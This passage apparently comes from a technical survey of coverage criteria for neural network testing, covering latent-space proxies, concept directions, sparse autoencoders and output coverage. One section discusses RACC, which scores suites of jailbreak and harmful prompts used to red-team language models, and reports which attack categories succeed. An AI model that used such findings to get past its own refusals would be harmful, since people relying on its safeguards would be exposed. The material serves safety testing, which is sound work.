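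Different types of VAE produced clearly different coverage scores for the same random test suites. The number of useful coordinates ranged from 4 to 15 for Fashion-MNIST and from 11 to 63 for CIFAR-10. With 20 intervals and t = 3, there are 1.32 million items to cover for the CIFAR-10 VAE with 11 useful coordinates and 318 million for the one with 63. Dola and colleagues recommend VAEs whose coordinates best match a normal distribution, and those also gave the highest coverage.

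A tester should therefore keep one version of the proxy fixed while improving a suite. When a new version is needed, the tester can use it to rescore both the old and new suites. To see how much a comparison depends on one training run, the tester can train several VAEs and check whether the suites rank in the same order under each.

Network proxies also cause a problem when the tested network changes. If a developer retrains a recurrent network, its hidden states may move to different parts of the grid. The developer can then rebuild the Markov chain, which changes the list of items to cover, or keep the old chain, which measures the new network against the old one's behaviour. An input proxy avoids this problem, but its score stays the same even if retraining makes the tested network much worse.

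### Newer generative models and embeddings

Recent work on latent spaces has focused on generating tests. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation for Testing* (Duan, 2025) creates inputs by moving between points in a latent space. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues) uses a VAE to search for realistic images that make systems such as traffic sign classifiers fail. These methods can supply tests for a coverage criterion, but finding failures in a latent space doesn't by itself measure how much of that space the tests have explored.

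Diffusion models produce more realistic images than the small VAEs in these experiments, but they are awkward to use for counting combinations because they have so many coordinates. A standard diffusion model starts from random noise with as many numbers as the image. Versions that work in a compressed space usually still have thousands of coordinates.

Large pretrained models could also serve as proxies. They turn an image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar embeddings. Using these models would extend proxy coverage to text, whereas Dola and colleagues tested IDC only on images. With 20 intervals per coordinate and t = 3, an embedding with 768 coordinates would have about 600 billion items to cover. The coordinates also need not follow a normal distribution, so IDC's way of choosing intervals and counting feasible items would not be justified.

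A tester could reduce the embedding to a few coordinates, or group the training inputs into clusters and count the clusters the suite reaches. The geometric diversity measure of Aghababaeyan and colleagues calculates a volume from a pretrained network's features instead of counting. Each option depends on which inputs the pretrained model represents as similar. If it places "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" close together, a suite could score well without testing whether a medical system distinguishes a safe dose from a dangerous one.

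## Coverage of concepts inside the network

A proxy model can lose details that the tested network relies on. Concept coverage avoids this by taking its items from the tested network's activations. Each item is a concept direction, a direction in activation space along which testers measure the presence of a concept such as "wheel" or "striped". The score shows which concepts a test suite evoked in the network. Unlike the named features in SEFAR's trees, which describe changes to an image, a concept direction measures the network's response to the image.

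### From a concept to a direction

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) distinguishes predefined concepts from mined ones. A person names each predefined concept and collects inputs with and without it, but the list can omit an important concept. Mined concepts come from an algorithm that searches the activations for patterns. A person may name these patterns afterwards, though nobody may understand some of them.

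The standard method for a predefined concept produces a concept activation vector. The tester runs both groups of inputs through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the groups. The classifier's weights are the vector. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, set a label t to 1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for inputs without it. Training then finds the smallest weights w, with a constant b, that satisfy

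t × (w · a + b) > 0

for every recorded activation vector a. (The usual condition is ≥ 1, because otherwise the weights could shrink towards zero.) A simpler method subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it.

Principal component analysis finds directions without using labels. It first finds the direction in which the activations of a calibration set vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on.

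A sparse autoencoder also mines directions, but it can find many more of them than the layer has neurons. It is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, and it minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature values.

The second term, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero on any one input. Each feature has its own direction in the layer. A sparse autoencoder learns from the tested network's activations, whereas the variational autoencoders used as proxy models learn from the inputs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as early examples of features in language models.

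### From an activation to a coverage score

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Two images with wheels produce the activations (6, 5) and (4, 3), and two without wheels produce (2, 0) and (0, 2). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1), and the difference between them is (4, 3). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the concept direction (0.8, 0.6).

To measure the concept in a new image, the tester subtracts the overall average, (3, 2.5), and projects the result onto the direction. For test P, with activations (5, 3), the reading is

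0.8 × (5 − 3) + 0.6 × (3 − 2.5) = 1.9.

Test Q, with activations (2, 4), has a reading of 0.1. If the threshold is 1, P covers the concept and Q doesn't.

A linear classifier with the widest possible margin gives a different direction, about (0.71, 0.71), because it depends only on the images nearest the boundary. Q's reading, measured from that boundary, is 1.06, so Q now covers the concept. The two methods give different results for Q even though both separate the original four images perfectly.

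Principal component analysis of the same four images gives (0.8, 0.6) as the first direction, because wheels account for most of the variation among them. The second direction is (−0.6, 0.8), which has no obvious name. The table adds a third test, R.

| Test | Activations | Reading, direction 1 | Reading, direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 3) | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| Q | (2, 4) | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| R | (4, 6) | 2.9 | 2.2 |

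Testers can calculate three kinds of score from such readings:

- single-concept coverage = (directions with a reading above the threshold on at least one test) ÷ (all directions)
- intensity coverage = (intervals of the readings that contain at least one test) ÷ (all intervals)
- pair coverage = (pairs of directions that both exceed the threshold on the same test) ÷ (all pairs).

P and Q together have full single-concept coverage, but their pair coverage is zero because neither test is high on both directions. Adding R raises pair coverage to 100%. For intensity coverage, suppose the tester divides each direction's range on the original four images in half. The ranges are −2.7 to 3.9 and −1.4 to 1.4. The three tests reach both halves of the first range but only the lower half of the second, because 1.8 and 2.2 are above the second range. They cover three of the four halves, so the score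 is 75%.

Principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which end is positive, so (0.6, −0.8) is an equally valid second direction. With that direction, the readings of Q and R would be −1.8 and −2.2, no test would exceed the threshold along it, and single-concept coverage would fall to 50%. Testers can prevent this by using absolute values or by counting the two ends as separate items.

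### RACC: six criteria for safety prompts

The fullest use of these ideas is *RACC*, which Zeming Wei and colleagues at Peking University released in February 2026 and revised in May. It assesses suites of harmful prompts that testers use to check whether a language model will refuse to answer. A prompt that the model answers anyway is a successful attack, or jailbreak. Wei and colleagues want a coverage score to rise when a suite gains successful attacks, but not when it gains benign prompts or rephrased copies of prompts it already contains.

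The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample 100 harmful prompts from a benchmark, balanced across its categories of harm, and record the model's internal activations for each one.
2. Subtract the average and keep the first 64 principal components as concept directions.
3. Project the activations of every test prompt onto the 64 directions.
4. Calculate six scores from the readings.

Three of the scores concern single components. The other three concern combinations, and two of those use 32 clusters formed from the calibration prompts' readings. These are the definitions with the default settings:

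| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Components with a reading above 5 on at least one prompt ÷ 64 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Components among the two strongest on at least one prompt ÷ 64 |
| Feature intensity coverage | Intervals reached, with ten per component ÷ 640 |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters whose centre is the nearest one to at least one prompt ÷ 32 |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of components that both exceed 2.5 on the same prompt ÷ 2,016 |
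| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters whose centre is the nearest one to at least one prompt, but more than 8 away from it ÷ 32 |

Wei and colleagues ran their main experiments on three chat models, Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, each with about seven billion parameters. They repeated the calculation in layers 15 to 18 of each model and averaged the results. The harmful prompts came from the benchmarks SorryBench (more than 400 prompts in 44 categories) and ORBench-Toxic (thousands of prompts in ten categories). The benign prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

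For comparison, Wei and colleagues averaged five neuron-level criteria (neuron coverage, top-k neuron coverage, top-k patterns, TensorFuzz clusters and NLC). They left out boundary and strong-activation coverage because they considered them impractical for language models, although Ren and colleagues had computed both on a model of the same size.

### What raised the scores

Wei and colleagues started with a plain suite of harmful prompts and added equal numbers of four kinds of prompt. The table gives the average change relative to the plain suite's score, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as 10%.

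| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More from the benchmark | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Rephrased copies | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Benign prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful attacks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

RACC's averages follow the intended order on both benchmarks. Its advantage is clearest with benign prompts, which hardly changed its score but raised the neuron-level average more than anything else did. When benign prompts replaced some of the harmful ones in SorryBench, RACC's average fell by 4.90%, while the neuron-level average rose by 16.76%.

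The neuron-level average is a weak baseline, however. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.25 was already 0.99 to 1.00 for the plain suites on all three models, so no added prompt could raise it noticeably. Most of the 21.56% came from top-k patterns, clusters and top-k neuron coverage. On Qwen, the plain SorryBench suite had 200 top-k patterns, every enlarged suite had 25% more, and every suite with replaced prompts still had 200, so this criterion apparently just measured the number of prompts. It was also legitimate for the neuron-level scores to rise, because everyday instructions add new topics. RACC is useful to a safety tester because that kind of diversity mostly doesn't affect it.

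RACC also has saturation problems. On Qwen, safety feature coverage and pairwise concept coverage were 0.99 to 1.00 for both plain suites. A saturated criterion automatically passes the test with benign prompts because its value can't rise. The fixed thresholds evidently didn't suit Qwen's range of activations. Wei and colleagues also propose a version that derives its settings from the calibration set.

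### Attack prompts compared with ordinary harmful prompts

The evidence that successful attacks raise RACC coverage more than other prompts do is much weaker. On SorryBench, adding successful attacks raised safety feature coverage by 5.01%, while adding the same number of random prompts from the benchmark raised it by 5.18%. The other five criteria rose more with attacks, as did all six on ORBench. For Vicuna, the average increase on SorryBench was almost the same with attacks (7.63%) as with random prompts (7.62%).

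Results on Vicuna also varied between experiments. Wei and colleagues report four experiments on SorryBench that include the same default settings. In three of them, attacks raised RACC's average by 0.01, 0.29 and 4.44 percentage points more than random additions did, and in the fourth they raised it by 2.98 points less.

That fourth experiment varied the thresholds and other settings. Across two benchmarks, six criteria and four settings for each, attacks added less coverage than random additions in 39 of 48 cases and more in only six. This contradicts Wei and colleagues' claim that attacks consistently added more coverage than the other prompts, whatever the setting. Benign and rephrased prompts usually added little in these tests too, so the low end of the intended order holds better than the high end.

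Two experiments show more convincingly that RACC responds to subject matter. In the first, which used prompts from ORBench, RACC's average was 21% higher for suites covering five categories of harm than for suites covering two, and 52% higher for suites covering ten. The neuron-level average changed by less than 4% in either case. Every suite had 100 prompts, so suite size doesn't explain the increases. If prompts already have category labels, though, a tester could get the same information by counting categories.

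In the second experiment, all the calibration prompts came from two categories. Test suites from the same two categories scored highest. The average score was 10% lower when only one category matched and 25% lower when neither did. The directions therefore reflect the calibration topics, as intended. But this also means a suite that covers new kinds of harm can score lower than one limited to the calibration categories.

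### Choosing prompts with RACC

Wei and colleagues then used coverage to choose prompts from a pool in which half were benign or rephrased. They ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage each would add to a fixed suite. For the SorryBench pool, the top half of the batches contained 74.7% of the useful prompts when ranked by single-component criteria, but only 25.3% when ranked by neuron-level criteria.

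Choosing at random would find about 50%, so the neuron-level ranking was informative but backwards. A tester who chose the lowest-ranked batches would also find 74.7%. On ORBench, the same reversal would find 62.4%, compared with RACC's average of 67.1%. Much of RACC's advantage in this task comes from favoring novelty only when it concerns harmful topics.

A second task comes closer to testing whether coverage helps find model failures. It used a pool of attack prompts, 70% of which had failed. The first half of the batches ranked by RACC contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with about 89 for the neuron-level ranking. They also covered about 38 of the 44 attack categories, compared with 33. This is a practical benefit, and a stronger result than the small differences between enlarged suites. But each batch contained prompts from a single category, and models refuse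 some categories more reliably than others. RACC may therefore have favored categories that are easy to attack rather than prompts that are likely to succeed within a category. Ranking prompts separately within each category would distinguish these explanations.

The evidence covers only fairly small models. A 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna gave broadly similar results, although on ORBench, attacks raised the average by only 5.14%, compared with 5.04% for random additions. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for much larger models.

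### Whether a direction tracks its concept

A reading along a direction is informative about a concept only if the direction responds to that concept and little else. If most training images with wheels also show roads, a classifier for wheels may partly detect roads. A photograph of an empty road could then count as covering the concept "wheel".

Even random directions can look meaningful. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) measured how much a network's output changed along different directions and found non-zero effects for random ones. They then checked two combinations that should be unrelated, colour for aprons and texture for sharks. The significance test from the original concept activation vector method indicated a relation in 100% of these checks.

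Their alternative is a permutation test. The tester shuffles the concept labels among the example images, trains new vectors on the shuffled labels, and repeats this many times. The real vector counts as meaningful only if its effect is larger than the effects of nearly all the shuffled vectors. With a correction for the number of tests, the rate of false findings fell to 0%. A similar control for coverage would compare RACC's 64 components with 64 random directions. If both ranked test suites in the same order, the ranking could not be attributed to the components.

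Principal components raise more doubts because nobody specifies what they should represent. RACC's calibration set contains only harmful prompts, so its components describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, which can include length, grammar and phrasing. They don't describe what separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues inspected the prompts with the highest readings on five components and gave the components names such as "violence and weapons" and "self-harm". The names fit the examples, but the two example prompts for each component also open with the same words, such as "Explain the concept of", so the components could partly represent the form of the request.

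In another example, the prompt that raised pairwise concept coverage most was a question about how to protect user data from hackers. It activated 24 components together, which covered 276 pairs, or 14% of the total. The benchmark includes this question among its toxic prompts, but most people would consider it harmless.

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's activations for concepts such as age, temperature, colour and day of the week form smooth curves and surfaces. The days of the week lie around a loop. If they were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart. Tuesday and Thursday would then each have a reading of 0.62 along the direction for Wednesday, so with a threshold of 0.5, a text about Tuesday would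 count as covering "Wednesday". Two perpendicular directions would locate every day on the circle, but neither would represent a particular day.

### Whether the list of concepts is complete

RACC's list comes from 100 prompts in the benchmark that also supplies the test suite. The two sets don't overlap, but they share categories and style, which makes good results easier to obtain. Calibrating on one benchmark and testing on another would be a stricter check. A kind of harm missing from the benchmark can be missing from both the list and the tests, and the coverage score won't reflect the gap.

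The size of the calibration set also limits how many components the list can contain. Once the average is subtracted, 100 prompts can produce at most 99 components, and ten prompts at most nine. When Wei and colleagues reduced the calibration set to ten prompts, successful attacks raised coverage less than random additions did. With 20 or more prompts, the intended order, in which attacks raise coverage more, largely returned.

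When tests leave an unnamed component uncovered, such as a neuron that stays inactive, there is no description of what kind of test is missing. Testers can read the calibration prompts with the highest readings on that component and write similar tests.

Sparse autoencoders can supply a much longer list of concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that they are useful mainly for discovering concepts that nobody has listed, and less useful for detecting known ones. In an earlier study with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. One reason is that the features lose information because they only approximate the activations. For coverage, this suggests using classifiers for concepts that the tester can name and autoencoders to search for missing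 ones.

### Autoencoder features as coverage items

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define a criterion whose items are sparse-autoencoder features. They call it feature activation coverage and use it to measure the variety of training data for language models. A feature counts as active on a text if its highest value on any token exceeds a threshold. A language model reads descriptions of the features and selects those relevant to the task. The score is

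feature activation coverage = (relevant features active in the data set) ÷ (relevant features active in a large reference collection).

The reference collection solves part of the problem of infeasible items, because every feature in the total has been active on at least one real text. As printed, the formula can exceed 100%, since a data set may activate relevant features that the reference collection doesn't. Counting only features that both activate would prevent this.

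The method also generates texts for missing features. For each one, a language model writes several texts from the feature's description. The method then gives the language model two of these texts as examples for writing more, one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. It keeps only the new texts that activate the feature above the threshold. A tester could generate missing tests in the same way, which is easier than writing tests for an unnamed component.

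Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between this coverage and a model's performance after training on the data. With 2,000 generated examples, they matched the results of an earlier method that used 300,000. This is strong evidence for using the criterion to choose training data, but it doesn't validate the criterion for testing, because a model can learn well from data that doesn't expose an existing model's failures. Validating the criterion against failures would require comparing test suites of equal size, as for structural coverage.

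*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses autoencoder features to find specific kinds of text on which one language model performs better than another. It searches for features that explain differences in performance, which could help a tester decide which features are worth covering, but it doesn't score how much a test suite covers.

### No fixed list of features

Feature coverage depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, which is the number of features it can learn. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might contain six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might contain nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then needs only one active feature instead of two.

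Suppose a test suite contains a red circle, a green square and a blue triangle. It covers all six features in the small dictionary (100%) but only three of the nine in the large one (33%). Neither dictionary is wrong. Coverage of the small one counts single properties, as 1-way coverage of an input model would, while coverage of the large one counts pairs.

Leask and colleagues found both effects of dictionary size in real language models. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2. Some added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Others represented much the same information as the smaller dictionaries, in a different form. When they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, a feature for "Einstein" split into features such as "scientist",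 "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary can therefore add missing concepts, but it can also combine existing ones into new coverage items.

Counting pairs of features is hardly practical, since a dictionary with 16,384 features has about 134 million of them.

Retraining can also change the list, as it does with a proxy model. Bhalla and colleagues explain that an autoencoder can divide a curved concept among its features in several equally valid ways, so two training runs may produce different features for the same data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

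Benchmarks offer limited help in choosing a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection for judging sparse autoencoders. Scores on two measures often got worse as an autoencoder trained for longer, and he recommends against using them. He also trained four similar variants of one design, each from three random starting points. On several measures, a different variant scored best for each starting point. The most reliable measure tests how well a few features identify known properties of a text across 113 data sets, but even it did not reliably separate similar variants.

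A small difference in benchmark scores is therefore a poor reason to choose one dictionary over another for measuring coverage. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes to see which suits the task. The ranking check for retrained proxy models also works here, with several dictionaries in place of the proxies.

### Whether the network uses the concept

A network can represent a concept without using it in a decision. In the two-neuron example, suppose the score for one class is

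3 × first neuron − 4 × second neuron.

Test P has activations (5, 3), which give a class score of 3. Moving P one unit along the wheel direction changes its activations to (5.8, 3.6), but the score is still 3. The layer perfectly separates images with and without wheels, but this class score doesn't depend on the wheel direction, so covering "wheel" would exercise nothing that affects the score.

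Pfau and colleagues turn this check into a measurement:

sensitivity = (class score after moving the activations along the concept direction) − (class score before).

To test it, they trained a network on images of lymph-node tissue in which the cancerous samples had artificially high contrast. They measured how the network's predictions changed when they altered the contrast of the images themselves, and compared this with the sensitivity to the contrast direction. Their method ordered pairs of images correctly 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the original method, which uses only the slope of the class score at the starting point. On clothing images with artificial textures, the figures were 64% and 53%, so the check is much less dependable for some concepts.

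To trace a concept's role back to the pixels of an image, Motzkus and colleagues start from an object detector's output, propagate relevance backwards to a chosen layer, keep the part that lies along the concept direction, and continue back to the image. If the result is faithful, removing the highlighted pixels should lower the detection score. For a car detector, the tester can see whether the wheels contributed to a particular detection or were only registered by the network. Motzkus and colleagues found large differences in how the detectors used different concept directions.

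Such checks are also necessary for safety prompts. A language model may represent that a request concerns violence whether it then refuses or complies. In that case, many prompts could cover the violence component without exercising the part of the model that determines whether it refuses. A tester can move the activations along the component and measure whether the probability of refusal changes. A component with a strong effect is a good candidate for testing at several intensities.

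A weak effect is harder to interpret, because the model may use the concept even when the intervention fails to show it. Bhalla and colleagues note that when a concept lies on a curve, moving along one straight direction can take the activations away from anything the model normally produces. Before dropping an item for lack of effect, a tester can also change the concept in the input, for example by replacing Wednesday with Thursday, and check whether the output changes.

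## Output coverage

In output coverage, the items to be covered come from the network's outputs, such as the classes a classifier can assign, the range of a motor command, or the kinds of answer a chatbot can give. Users and other systems receive these outputs directly, so a tester doesn't have to ask whether the network uses them, as they would with concepts. Most of the criteria need only inputs and outputs, so they can be used on a model that is accessible only through a vendor's interface.

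### Correct labels and predicted labels

Suppose a classifier sorts images into pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and a suite of 100 images gives these results:

| Correct label | Predicted pedestrian | Predicted cyclist | Predicted car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The suite contains all three classes, so coverage of correct labels is 100%. The network never predicted "cyclist", so coverage of predicted labels is 67%.

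Coverage of correct labels is the same for every network, because it equals 1-way coverage of an input model whose only factor is the class. Coverage of predicted labels depends on the network but needs no human labels, so a tester can calculate it for an unlabelled pool. Here the missing prediction is a sign of a serious fault, because the network misclassified all ten cyclists. If the suite had no cyclists, the tester would learn nothing about the network from the same gap. The tester needs both scores to distinguish these cases.

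A tester can also treat each of the nine cells as an item. This suite fills five of them, or 56%. Six cells represent mistakes, so no suite could cover more than 33% on a perfect classifier. That makes 100% a strange target for a test suite, but counting cells is a reasonable way to measure how many kinds of mistake a search has found.

Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, measure how evenly a suite represents the classes:

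class balance = (tests in the class × number of classes) ÷ (all tests).

The ideal balance is 1. In the example, pedestrians have a balance of 1.2, cyclists 0.3 and cars 1.5. The printed formula divides by the number of classes instead of the number of tests, which can't produce the stated ideal. Of the five image collections in the study, only SVHN, a set of house number photographs, had a clearly unbalanced test set. A balanced test set gives the tester enough images of each class to estimate its failure rate, but it is less representative if some digits are more common on real houses.

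### Inputs near a decision boundary

A classifier usually converts its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest probability is its confidence. Mani and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign that an input lies near a decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes from one class to another. For each class, they calculate

boundary share = (tests in the class with a confidence between θ₁ and θ₂) ÷ (tests in the class).

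The tester chooses the limits θ₁ and θ₂. A pairwise version applies the same idea to each pair of classes, because a suite may contain many images that could be either a 1 or a 7 but none that could be either a 3 or a 9. Ten classes have 45 pairs, and 1,000 classes have 499,500.

Confidence alone doesn't show whether an image is near the boundary between two classes. An image with the probabilities 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 has the same confidence as one with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but only the first is nearly a tie between two classes. A tester who compares the two highest probabilities can distinguish these images and identify the two closest classes. Even then, adversarial examples show that a tiny alteration can change the prediction for an image with a confidence of 99%.

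Neither class balance nor boundary share meets the requirement in the critique of NLC that adding tests never lowers a coverage score. If four of a class's ten tests are near a boundary, its boundary share is 40%, and adding ten tests that are not near a boundary lowers it to 20%. The tester can avoid this by counting the boundaries that have at least a set number of tests near them, such as 20.

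The boundary share also depends on the network. ResNet and VGG, the more accurate networks, placed most MNIST and SVHN test images close to the centre of their class in activation space. LeNet was less accurate but had better coverage. Mani and colleagues suggest that the standard test sets may not have tested the accurate networks thoroughly. Another possibility is that these networks separate the classes so well that few natural images lie near a boundary. In that case, improving a network lowers its coverage, and the tester may not find realistic images to raise it again.

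To fill the gaps, Mani and colleagues altered the activations of existing images, moving them towards a class centre or a boundary. These are the results for ResNet-20 on 1,000 tests derived from MNIST:

| Tests near a boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 73% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 70% | 37% |
| 100% | 10% |

The middle rows are consistent with mixing tests with 100% accuracy and tests with 10% accuracy, so the only new information is the 10% figure, which random guessing among ten digits would match. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy near the boundaries was between 0% and 2%, again close to guessing. If the tests lay between two classes, one of which was correct, the network should have been right about half the time, so the altered activations had probably lost most of their information about the intended class. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that some of these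 points may not correspond to any valid image, so the experiment is weak evidence that natural images near a boundary would reveal so many failures.

### Several labels at once

A photo-tagging system may assign "dog", "bicycle" and "tree" to one image. Such a network can recognise each object alone and still miss a dog beside a bicycle, so testers count combinations of labels. *ATOM*, by Hu, Wu and colleagues, and LV-CIT both test these systems without access to the network's internals. According to Guo and colleagues, ATOM counts combinations of k labels, while LV-CIT measures the share of label-value combinations covered, where each label is either present or absent.

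Twenty labels form 190 pairs. Each pair has four present/absent combinations, so there are 760 combinations to cover. Each of the 20 objects is either present or absent in an image, so one image covers exactly one combination for every pair, or 25% of the total. If all combinations were possible, eight well-chosen images would be enough for full coverage. One would show all 20 objects, and each object would also appear in exactly two of the other seven, with no two objects appearing in the same two images.

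The present/absent score can be misleading for ordinary photographs. Suppose there are 20 labels and a suite contains 20 images, each showing a different object alone. For every pair of labels, the suite includes an image with only the first, an image with only the second, and images with neither. It therefore covers 570 of the 760 present/absent combinations, or 75%, although no image shows two objects together. If only the 190 combinations with both labels present are counted, the same suite scores zero. Covering all 190 with at most three objects per image takes at least 67 images, because each object must be in at least ten images to appear with the other 19.

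Some combinations are impossible by definition. If every car is also a vehicle, no correctly labelled image can have "car" present and "vehicle" absent. Other combinations are rare but possible, such as a whale and a sofa, which could appear together if a living room contained a toy whale. The tester has to decide whether to exclude such pairs from the total. LV-CIT can create rare pairs because it assembles images from separate objects, but the network may then fail because the picture looks artificial rather than because of the combination.

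The difference between correct and predicted labels is even larger with multiple labels than with single labels. Liu (2024) reports that altered images can make a multi-label classifier output every label in a data set. One such image would cover all 190 pairs of predicted labels, even though some of the predicted objects are not in the image.

### Outputs on a continuous scale

For a network that outputs numbers, the tester can divide each output's range into K intervals:

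output-interval coverage = (intervals that at least one test reaches) ÷ (K × number of outputs).

Dividing the output range into intervals has the same form as k-multisection coverage, but the gaps are easier to understand. If no test produces a steering angle above 20 degrees, the tester can see which behaviour is missing, which isn't possible from an empty interval for a hidden neuron.

*Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this criterion to test networks for visual prostheses, which stimulate the retina or the brain's visual cortex to produce an artificial form of sight. The network, called an encoder, turns a camera image into electrical pulses. For a retinal implant with 225 electrodes, it sets the strength, frequency and duration of the pulses at each electrode, which makes 675 outputs. With ten intervals per output, there would be 6,750 items to cover, and one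 image would cover 10% of them.

Unsafe pulses can damage tissue, so the encoder's outputs must respect four limits:

- Each pulse must fit into the time that its frequency allows.
- The charge at each electrode must stay below a maximum (0.628 microcoulombs for the retinal implant).
- The total current must stay below a maximum (6 milliamperes).
- No more than a set number of electrodes may be active at once (100).

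A second criterion measures how close the tests come to these limits. It divides each quantity by its limit, so values below 1 are safe, and counts the intervals of this ratio that the tests reach. For example, a pulse of 400 microamperes that lasts two milliseconds delivers 0.8 microcoulombs, which gives a ratio of 1.27. At 300 pulses per second, each cycle lasts only 3.3 milliseconds. The two halves of the pulse together take four milliseconds, so the timing ratio is 1.2 and the pulse is physically impossible.

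A third criterion keeps only two intervals for each limit, safe and violated. Two limits apply to each of the 225 electrodes and two to the whole implant, so the retinal encoder has 2 × 225 + 2 = 452 limits and 904 items. If the encoder never breaks a limit, a test suite can reach 50% but no more, however long the search lasts. The best possible result for items that represent dangerous outputs is therefore that they stay uncovered after a serious attempt to cover them.

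Downing and colleagues searched for violations using a coverage-guided test generator that altered images, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them. They compared 11 coverage criteria and four simpler strategies, giving each the same computing time and six sets of starting images.

The criteria based on output intervals and on closeness to the limits did best overall on the number and diversity of violations combined, ahead of neuron coverage and random images. One simple strategy kept altering the image that had already caused the most violations. On the visual cortex encoders, it scored 2.80 for the number of violations on a normalised scale but −0.94 for diversity, because it mostly found variants of the same failure.

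The criterion based on the limits rewards the search for approaching the same limits that define a violation, so its success is unsurprising. The result for output intervals is stronger evidence for output coverage, because the interval criterion doesn't use the limits. However, one of the two diversity measures rewards variation in the outputs, which also favours output criteria. The tests used simulated patients and heavily altered images, so the number of violations isn't an estimate of how often a real device would produce them.

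Downing and colleagues also used the search to compare encoders. The original retinal encoder produced more than 500,000 impossible pulses and excessive charges. Training penalties on frequency or pulse duration reduced the total number of violations relative to a later baseline encoder. But the version with both penalties exceeded the charge limit more often than that baseline, though it produced few impossible pulses. The total alone would not show this increase, which is a good reason to count each kind of dangerous output separately.

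Where the tester measures the output also matters. Existing implants have safeguards that reduce or block unsafe pulses. Measuring after these safeguards shows what the patient would receive, but not how often the safeguards had to reduce or block the encoder's pulses.

### States and actions of a controller

A controller's output is right or wrong only in relation to the situation. Braking is correct behind a stationary car and dangerous on an empty motorway. Shi and colleagues proposed criteria in 2024 for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. As Guo and colleagues describe them, some criteria divide the ranges of states and actions seen in training into sections, while others check whether tests reach the ends of those ranges. Another counts combinations:

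state-action coverage = (different state-action pairs in the tests) ÷ (all possible state-action pairs).

Suppose a driving agent's state consists of the distance to the car ahead, divided into four intervals, and its own speed, divided into five. With three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate), the 20 states give 60 state-action pairs. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state can cover at most 20 pairs, or 33%, so an agent that behaves more erratically can score higher.

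Some of the missing state-action pairs should not occur, such as accelerating at high speed towards a car just ahead. It is more useful to check first that the tests reached every state, then examine the agent's actions in each one. The fact that an agent never accelerated at high speed near another car is informative only if the tests put it in that situation many times. Shi and colleagues also count combinations of two or more state features, much like t-way coverage, which helps when there are too many features to cover every complete state.

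### Types of response in language models

Free text has no usable list of outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of just 20 tokens, and almost all are gibberish. Guo and colleagues note that coverage research has rarely dealt with generative models, so testers have few established criteria to borrow. They have to group the responses first, and there are three natural ways to do so:

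| Source of the items | Examples | How the tester identifies them |
|---|---|---|
| Type of response | Full answer, partial answer, refusal, request for clarification | A person or a classifier reads the response |
| Action taken | Sends an email, deletes a file, makes a payment | A log records each action |
| Rule broken | Reveals private data, exceeds a spending limit | An automatic check, a person or a classifier |

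For an agent, which is a language model that uses software tools, actions are the easiest outputs to count. The available tools form a finite list, and a log of the agent's actions is more reliable than its description of what it did. But the log may not be enough to decide whether an email broke a rule, because that depends on what the email contained and who was allowed to read it.

Response types are most informative when combined with what the prompt required. A model that refuses every harmless question and answers every harmful one still covers both "refusal" and "full answer". As with the three-class example, the tester needs a table of required and actual responses. Five response types and ten prompt categories would give 50 items.

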